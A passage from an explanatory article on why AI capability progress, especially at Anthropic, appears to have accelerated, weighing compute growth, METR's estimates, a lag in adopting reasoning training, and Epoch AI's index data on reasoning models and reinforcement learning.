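Anthropic's total compute spending has also grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Research compute was therefore growing very quickly, but it could explain an acceleration only if it was growing faster than before, and these figures don't show that. They are rough, stop at the end of June and don't show whether Anthropic moved chips from training to experiments. Regular figures of the kind Anthropic has proposed would help a lot to settle the question if they separated experiments from training.

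If Tadepalli is right, AI and chips both contributed to the acceleration, and neither would have had as much effect alone. METR's failure to find a bottleneck also fits this view, because Anthropic has ordered enormous amounts of compute for the coming years. According to The Decoder, compute is the only remaining limit on the pace in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI fully takes over its own development.

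In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the acceleration may simply reflect Anthropic getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's index, each company's models sped up once. OpenAI's began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025.

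This would explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. It also partly fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It differs from METR's view of why Anthropic was still improving so quickly in October 2026, but METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

### What reasoning models added

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models also brought a one-time jump in scores when they first appeared.

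Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the steeper trend. Training compute for frontier models grew about fivefold a year both before and after reasoning models arrived, although the recent data are sparse. Growth in world chip sales slowed, but labs got considerably more improvement than before from the compute they added.

Scores on the index rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the gains can be roughly divided between compute and better methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 2.8 to 3.5, compute accounts for 56% to 61% of the doublings. Compute would then account for about 3.5 of the 6 points a year that models gained without reasoning. Larger training runs of the old kind would account for only about a quarter of the 14 points a year that models gain now.

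That estimate of what the added compute contributes is low, because researchers also needed compute for the experiments that led to reasoning models and other improvements in method. Reasoning also gave labs new ways to use chips. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, models began writing out their reasoning before answering, labs used much more reinforcement learning, and models used more compute for each answer. The first change is a new method, but the other two cost money. Because all three came together, the trend can't show how much each contributed.

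Another of Epoch AI's measures suggests that the gains depended on where labs directed this training. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that labs have recently emphasized. Epoch AI has only about a year of earlier scores, so it could have missed a change. The measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up much less in fields where answers are harder to check.

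Added spending will probably matter more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of labs' training compute. A lab that spends 2% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise the total by only 18%. Once the share reaches half, doubling the amount raises the total by 50%. The forum post about METR's time horizons predicts that progress will slow at that point, because labs will no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning much faster than their overall supply of chips.
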